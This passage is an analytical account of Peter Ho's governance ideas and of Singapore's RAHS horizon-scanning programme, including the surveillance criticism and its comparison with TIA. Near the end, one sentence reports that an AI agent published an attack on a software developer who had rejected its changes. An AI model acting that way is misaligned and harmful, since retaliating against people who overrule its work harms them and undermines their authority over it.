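In 2010 Ho warned that the present always looks logical in hindsight, even though the same decisions could have led to a different outcome. A fairer test of his idea would be to list black elephants in advance and count how many occur. He came close to proposing this in 2018, when he recommended Britain's National Risk Register, an official list of the most serious dangers, as a way to start a national conversation.

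Ho has applied the idea to Singapore more cautiously. In the question session after his first lecture, he conceded that the government had missed early signs of climate change before flash floods hit Orchard Road, a major shopping street, in 2010. It discovered only when the floods persisted that rainfall had become more intense and that the drains needed upgrading. "The question is how long we take to respond," he said. That December Yong asked him whether poor maintenance of Singapore's trains was a black elephant. Ho replied that apportioning blame in this way was unhelpful and that the main thing was to solve the problem. That is sensible advice for repairing a railway, but the term describes a problem that people saw and did nothing about, and learning from such a failure requires asking who they were and why they did not act.

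### Choosing which risks to act on

Ho accepted in ETHOS that a government cannot act on every risk it sees. His example was an asteroid large enough to destroy the Earth. Singapore could not meaningfully prepare for one at a bearable cost, and voters may object if a government spends heavily on events that never happen. In 2018, however, he thought a severe solar storm deserved more attention because it could knock out power grids for months. The two cases presumably differ in cost and likelihood, but he gave no rule for deciding which risks to act on.

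He suggested instead that a country must agree that a risk exists before it will pay to reduce it. His model was the Netherlands, where a fifth of the land lies below sea level and almost everyone supports spending on dykes. By his account, though, the Dutch spent billions on flood protection after the catastrophic flood of 1953, and Thailand began its large flood programme after the 2011 floods. Disaster helped produce the agreement in both countries. A black elephant is a risk that people have not agreed to confront, so a government that waits for consensus may leave it unaddressed.

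### From single agencies to the whole nation

One of Ho's remedies is to bring more people into governing. In his first lecture he described a progression from "Government-by-Agency", in which each ministry handles its own share of a problem, to a whole-of-government approach. The next step would be a "Whole-of-Nation" approach that includes businesses, civil society and ordinary citizens. His example was the response to the militant network Jemaah Islamiyah. The security agencies dealt with the immediate threat, while Muslim religious teachers started a group to rehabilitate detainees, and companies helped develop protective systems. Ho called breaking down barriers between agencies "Sisyphean" and said that a leader must often nag.

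The "dialectic of governance" in the title of Ho's third lecture means letting diverse views surface and weighing them to find a practical solution, according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *The Paradox of Singapore and the Dialectic of Governance* (2017). Yu (2017) explained in *2016/17 IPS-Nathan Lectures* that Ho did this in the lecture by setting opposing ideas, such as order and disorder, against each other.

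Ho's strongest evidence for involving the public came from the smoke haze of 2013 (extract in Yong, 2017, *IPS-Nathan Lectures 2016.17*). Doctors and internet users pointed out that the government's main pollution index left out PM2.5, fine particles that are especially harmful to children, the elderly and people with heart disease. Some Singaporeans bought equipment and took their own readings. The government at first replied that too many figures would confuse people. Six days after the haze began, it started publishing hourly PM2.5 readings, and in April 2014 it added PM2.5 to the index.

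The public had less effect at Bukit Brown, Singapore's oldest cemetery. In 2011 the government announced that it would build a road through the cemetery. Heritage groups protested, but the government maintained that it needed the land. During the haze, citizens had noticed a gap in the data that officials could fix, but at Bukit Brown the two sides wanted different things, and more information would not have settled the matter. Ho said in the question session that people understand that some decisions will displease them, but want the government to involve them "early, not late in the day". Early involvement could make a decision easier to accept, but the government would still have to judge when to give way.

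### Safe-fail experiments

Because nobody can calculate a policy's effects in a complex system, Ho recommends trying policies on a small scale first, an approach he called "safe-fail" experimentation in 2025. If a trial succeeds, the government expands it, and if it fails, the damage is small and officials learn something. In his second lecture (*A Smart Nation limited only by imagination*, 2017), he had already pointed to the central bank's "regulatory sandbox", in which companies could test new financial products within controlled limits, and to a trial of driverless cars in one district. In *Singapore's Success Depends on Not Being Afraid to Change*, he added that a small state can test policies and correct its mistakes more easily than a large one.

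Ho contrasts safe-fail with "fail-safe", which he takes to mean risking nothing and achieving nothing. Engineers use "fail-safe" for a system that stays safe when part of it breaks, which is close to what he wants from an experiment. Safe-fail experiments also suit a payment app better than a sea wall, because nobody can stage a small version of a rare disaster to test the wall. And if outcomes depend on how millions of people interact, as Ho's own theory holds, a policy that works in one district may have different results across the country.

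### Mavericks in a state with a dominant party

Ho wants organisations to tolerate mavericks, people who challenge accepted views, but his view of how much protection they need has varied. In 2010 he wrote that groups tend to reject mavericks, who will disappear unless some mechanism protects them. In 2017 he said that leaders should tolerate them "only up to a point", because anyone who gives up after an official rebuff was never a real maverick, and he called this a Darwinian process. This test favours persistent officials, who are not necessarily right, and junior officials risk more by persisting than senior ones do. In 2025 Ho dropped the test and spoke of protecting space for experimental thinking.

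Politics makes dissent harder. The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed Singapore since 1959, so today's civil servants have only worked for ministers from one party. At a forum in February 2017, weeks before Ho's lectures, academics and former senior civil servants lamented that officials were reluctant to put contrary views to ministers (Yong, 2017). "We need more naysayers," said Kishore Mahbubani, then dean of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy.

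After one of the lectures, an audience member asked Ho what would happen if the unexpected event were the fall of the PAP. When Yong raised the question again in December, Ho laughed and said, "You cannot rule this kind of scenario out." He added that he had been "chewed out" by ministers many times and that officials sometimes had to tell them "this is a dumb idea". Ministers would not ignore such advice, he said, if officials argued it well. He gave no examples, and outsiders cannot check how often these conversations happen because they are private.

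In the same interview, Ho said that the civil service and the PAP had worked together for so long that they had an "instinctive understanding" of each other. He was unsure whether this was good or bad, but thought it saved time and reduced friction. His own theory gives a reason to worry, because people who think alike are likely to overlook the same risks.

### Reserves of imagination

In 2025 Ho proposed that countries keep "reserves of imagination" as they keep financial reserves. Singapore saves money for economic crises and gets its water from local rainfall, imports, recycling and desalination, so it does not depend on any one source. He argued that a government should likewise keep people with a range of backgrounds and ways of thinking, even when it has no immediate use for them.

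These people would build a store of patterns to draw on in a crisis. Ho took this idea from Gary Klein's research on firefighters, who have no time to compare options, so they act on the first pattern from experience that resembles the fire in front of them. Officials could acquire such patterns through scenario exercises and real emergencies. Ho thought most of this would cost little because governments could build it into existing training. He said the main drawback was the discomfort that new ideas cause in a bureaucracy.

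Much of this was already in his second lecture, *Governing in the Anthropocene*, which had sections on reserves, experimentation and imagination in 2017. By 2025 he gave citizens a much smaller part and treated whole-of-government mainly as a way to bring different kinds of thinking to a problem. In 2017 he called black elephants "the evil spawn of our cognitive biases", but in 2025 he said that they emerge from the interconnectedness of the world. The earlier explanation was better, because interconnection helps to explain why damage spreads but not why people ignore a danger they have already seen.

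A finance ministry can count its reserves, but nobody can measure whether a government has enough imagination or know beforehand whether its stored patterns will fit the next crisis. Ho said that SARS, the financial crisis and Covid-19 had all shown the value of having reserves of imagination and stored patterns. But the pattern from SARS misled Singapore's planners about Covid-19 as well as helping them.

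## Data analysis and artificial intelligence in his work and statements

In 2002, while he was a Permanent Secretary at the defence ministry, Ho began meeting people who thought software could help governments notice threats earlier. Their ideas led to RAHS, the Singapore government's horizon-scanning programme. One of them, the retired American admiral John Poindexter, also made the programme controversial.

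### The meeting with John Poindexter

Poindexter had been US national security adviser under Ronald Reagan. On the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he and his friend Brian Sharkey decided to ask DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to back a system for "total information awareness" of terrorist plans, according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006). By the following summer Poindexter was running DARPA's Total Information Awareness (TIA) programme.

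TIA was meant to gather emails, phone logs, internet searches, travel bookings, card payments and medical reports. Analysts would write scenarios of how terrorists might prepare an attack, and software would search the records for signs of those preparations. This description comes from *The Social Laboratory* (Harris, 2014), a Foreign Policy article that is the best-known account of Ho's role. Techdirt's *Singapore's Precarious Surveillance State The Envy Of US Intelligence Agencies* reproduced long passages from it.

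In a speech in March 2007, Ho recalled that Poindexter had briefed him for an hour in Washington. He said he was impressed by the "sheer audacity" of the idea that a government might find "the proverbial needle in the haystack" by connecting a vast number of databases. The speech appears in the programme's own book, *Thinking about the Future: Strategic Anticipation and RAHS* (2008), which the National Security Coordination Secretariat published with RSIS.

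The two accounts differ on the date of the first meeting. Ho said he met Poindexter in July 2002, three months before the Bali bombings. Harris wrote that SARS struck Singapore four months after Ho came home, which would put the visit late in the year, after the bombings. The men may have met twice. July is the more specific date, and Ho was speaking only five years after the event, though he joked in the speech about his "faulty memory". If July is correct, the bombings cannot have prompted the first meeting, although Singapore had already discovered Jemaah Islamiyah at home by then.

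Ho was also interested in NORA, a system designed by the software engineer Jeff Jonas. It connected databases to find hidden relationships between people, and Las Vegas casinos used it to identify cheats. Jonas convinced Ho that NORA would have identified all but one of the September 2001 hijackers. Another of Jonas's tools anonymized data, which Ho considered important if agencies were to share sensitive records.

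### The SARS simulation

Months after the SARS outbreak of 2003 ended, Ho and his colleagues ran a simulation to see whether Poindexter's methods could have detected it. Ho told Harris that the result was very encouraging, but would not say what information they had used. Harris thought the government might have used private messages, financial data, transport records and medical information without consent or a court's approval, but he had no evidence that it had.

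The simulation was a weak test because Ho's team already knew that there had been an outbreak, whereas an analyst in early 2003 would have had to pick out the same signs from many that did not point to one. To judge the result, outsiders would need to know how early the system would have given a warning and how many false alarms it would have raised. In his 2007 speech, Ho said that SARS had convinced him to start horizon scanning, but he did not mention the simulation.

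### How RAHS works

Sources date RAHS to 2004, 2005 or 2007 because they count from different stages. A security review identified the need for it in 2004, and Ho's colleagues turned the idea into a definite project in mid-2005. The government showed a working prototype in March 2007 and finished the first version that October. Ho remembered "general scepticism all round" in 2005. When decision-makers finally approved the project, he sensed they would hold him responsible for it.

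The National Security Coordination Centre led the work with two Singaporean defence technology agencies and two foreign consultants, John Petersen and David Snowden. Petersen, of the American think tank the Arlington Institute, studied rare, high-impact surprises. Snowden had devised the Cynefin framework, which later became part of the Scenario Planning Plus toolkit. Ho said he found Snowden "quite incomprehensible" when they first met. Workshops on Cynefin in about 2003 produced little, but Ho kept returning to the idea because it helped him see why scenario planning was not enough.

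An analyst using RAHS starts with a question, usually about the next two to five years. The software collects text, mainly from published sources, and helps to sort it. The analyst or the software then tags each item by its content and context, and the system displays the tags so that the analyst can look for clusters or oddities. In Snowden's example, which used public material about the Iranian government, the display would show where the government's position was firm and where it might change, rather than predict what Iran would do. A decision-maker could go from the display to the original items.

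Analysts can also build models, such as system maps that show the factors in a problem and how they influence each other. A map of food supplies might link drought to harvests, harvests to prices, and prices to export bans that push prices up further. Another tool uses morphological analysis to eliminate impossible scenarios. Analysts can then set the system to scan incoming material for a particular pattern, and share their work with other agencies over a classified network.

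Humera Khan, who assessed the models in the programme's book, found that none in the first version could simulate change over time or include chance. A system map could show that two factors reinforced each other, but it treated everything as happening at once. This was a serious limitation because Ho wanted the system for complex problems. Khan recommended adding methods such as agent-based modelling, which gives many simulated people simple rules and shows what their interactions produce.

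Decision-makers mostly receive the results as reports, visual displays and workshops. Lock Pin Chew, then director of the programme office, described how it was organised to Brockmann (2013) in *Integrating Foresight into Policy*. From January 2012 the office had one centre that wrote publications, another that trained officials and helped them use foresight in decisions, and a third that tested new tools. Its projects included studies of public feeling about housing and of merit in schools. Chew said that many officials accepted the value of foresight but were too busy with immediate problems, and that ideas that went against mainstream thinking needed support from senior leaders.

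When Brockmann asked for successful projects, Chew listed partnerships and public exercises but did not name a shock that RAHS had detected in advance. It may have detected one, since a security programme might keep such a warning secret, but there is clearer public evidence that agencies used RAHS than that it gave them early warning.

### Open sources and private records

According to the programme's book, RAHS used "mainly open source information", which does not rule out other sources. The planned network included agencies working on counter-terrorism intelligence, disease surveillance and maritime security, which would normally hold non-public information. The book does not list other sources or mention private messages, bank records or medical files.

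Snowden gave more details in March 2007 in *un wired*, a Cynefin Co blog post. Experts would first assemble relevant material and index it by abstract qualities such as intent or emotional intensity. The programmers would turn this index into algorithms and send them to government departments, which would run them on data they already held. The departments would return only metadata describing the patterns found, and none of the original records. The system would then combine all the departments' results.

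Snowden offered this as an answer to the ethical problem of sharing information between departments. It reduces the number of people who see a record and avoids a single huge database like the one TIA's critics feared. But it also means that at least part of the design could analyse government records that were not open sources. Whether those records concerned private individuals would depend on the department, and Snowden did not say which departments took part.

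The National Security Coordination Centre also wrote that RAHS "does not perform data mining", meaning that the software did not extract patterns from databases and then use them to identify threats automatically. In a second post for The Cynefin Co, however, Snowden wrote that Singapore did have data-mining capability from other suppliers, "but not TIA". The disagreement may be partly about what counts as data mining. RAHS did process text automatically and match new material to known patterns, but by the centre's account a person decided what a match meant.

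### The surveillance criticism

The US Congress stopped funding TIA in 2003 after protests about privacy. Four years later, in the week that Singapore unveiled the RAHS prototype, the Wired article *Son of TIA Will Mine Asian Data* (Weinberger, 2007) called RAHS "an even more ambitious incarnation" of the American scheme. It described RAHS as an attempt to collect and mine data across all government agencies.

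In *Singapore's Vast Data Mining Program*, the security expert Schneier (2007) was troubled that a project Congress had stopped could be developed abroad and sold back to the United States. Government Executive had already reported that Poindexter's research had continued in the United States, with the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, as one of its biggest patrons. Singapore was therefore not the only place where his ideas continued after the vote, but this does not answer the privacy concern.

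Others doubted that the method would work at all. The Register's *Singapore invests in TIA snake oil* (2007) argued that such searches mostly flag innocent people, while real terrorists learn to avoid detection. Arithmetic supports the first point. If a country of five million people contains ten plotters, a system that wrongly flags just 1% of everyone else will produce about 50,000 false alarms.

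Snowden replied that he agreed with "more or less everything" The Register had written about the weakness of data mining compared with experienced people. He said his part of RAHS was meant to help officials see a problem from several cultural perspectives and did not try to predict attacks. The programme's book makes a similar defence, citing the high false-alarm rates of automatic warning systems as a reason to leave judgement to analysts. This answers the arithmetical objection well, but an analyst who reads private records without permission still invades people's privacy.

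Snowden also rejected the comparison with TIA. He wrote that RAHS drew on Genoa II, a parallel DARPA project he had worked on, which helped decision-makers interpret information and did not try to search everything. This is hard to accept in full, because Ho himself called RAHS "a very modest version of TIA" and thought it unfortunate that the Americans had shut TIA down. Poindexter was also still advising RAHS. The published text of the speech mentions an event in October 2007, so someone revised it months after the Wired article and kept the comparison. Snowden was probably right about his own contribution, while Ho was describing the ambition of the whole programme.

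One use proposed in the programme's book gives the critics a better case than the comparison with TIA does. Hoo Tiang Boon, one of the book's editors, considered how RAHS might help analysts understand people who adopt extremist views without being recruited. He recommended that early warning cover "radical but non-violent activities", including visible support for extremist causes, because people who engage in them might influence others. He proposed modelling how radicalisation happens and did not describe software that searched for individuals, but an analyst who followed his advice would examine people's opinions as well as plans for violence.

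According to Harris, by 2014 officials were using RAHS well beyond its original purpose, for budgets, immigration policy, housing and school planning. They were also considering analysing Facebook and Twitter posts to "gauge the nation's mood", including the potential for unrest. Ho had encouraged uses outside security in 2007, saying they would enrich the system. Social media posts are often public, so a programme could monitor political feeling closely while still using mainly open sources.

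Singapore's law gave citizens little protection if officials went further. Harris wrote that its privacy laws were "virtually nonexistent" by American standards. The Wall Street Journal's *Singapore Is Taking the ‘Smart City’ to a Whole New Level* (2016) reported that the government could use data from a planned network of city sensors for law enforcement or surveillance without going to court or consulting citizens. The sensors were a separate project, but the report shows how few outside checks applied to government data. A senior official, whom Harris did not name, told him that people felt they had nothing to worry about unless they were criminals or opponents of the government, though in a democracy opponents should not have to worry either.

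Ho did not address these objections in his 2007 speech, apart from expressing interest in making shared data anonymous. Government publications show that RAHS was more than a copy of TIA and that analysts were meant to make the judgements. The government has not said what the non-public sources were, what data went into the SARS simulation, or whether anyone outside the programme checked how officials used it. There is no public evidence that RAHS searched Singaporeans' private messages or bank records, but no published audit rules it out.

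### What Ho has said about artificial intelligence

Ho's remarks on AI are brief. In his 2017 lectures he mentioned a trial of driverless cars, but as an example of testing a policy on a small scale. Two years later, in an interview for GovInsider's *Revealed*, he named AI as one of three "weak signals" that deserved attention, along with climate change and the rise of nationalism and populism in Western politics.

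By then, the Centre for Strategic Futures had spent a few years debating how AI would affect jobs and society. Ho said that "we" mostly judge technology by what it could do for the economy, "but you should be looking at where the downsides are as well." "We" could mean Singapore, which would make the remark a mild criticism of its government, but he may have meant governments or people in general.

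By 2019 AI was hardly a weak signal, since companies and governments were already investing heavily in it. The term fits AI's social effects better, because they were still uncertain. Ho did not say which jobs he thought were at risk or what a government should do for people who lost them.

Ho mentioned AI only once in his November 2025 keynote, in the closing lines, where he suggested that in an age of AI, "imagination may prove our most valuable contribution to governance". Earlier, he had contrasted analysis, which works backward from data, with imagination, which works forward to things that have not happened yet. He may have expected machines to take over more of the analysis, but he did not say so.

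If he meant that people would supply the original ideas, this division no longer holds in mathematics, where AI systems have found new results of their own. This weakens his suggestion but does not refute it, because Ho was speaking of policy, where people disagree about what they want and no computer can check the answer.

Ho did not take a position in either the interview or the keynote on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on how governments should regulate the most advanced models. His advice to look for downsides is too general to show what he would think about either.

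The staff of the Centre for Strategic Futures have been more specific. In *Honing Our Edge*, a blog post that gives its authors' own views, Tse (2026) described an hour-long meeting every Monday at which the staff discuss odd pieces of news. One example was an AI agent that published an attack on a software developer who had rejected its changes. The team still finds these signals itself. Tse wrote that AI "doesn't do 'weird' very well" and tends to underrate very recent or local events because its training data contains little about them.

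Tse gave no test results. An AI system that searches current news can avoid part of this problem, though it may still rank a strange item too low. The centre is experimenting with AI to analyse signals that people have already found. This nearly reverses the original plan for RAHS, in which software would sort through the mass of material and people would interpret it.
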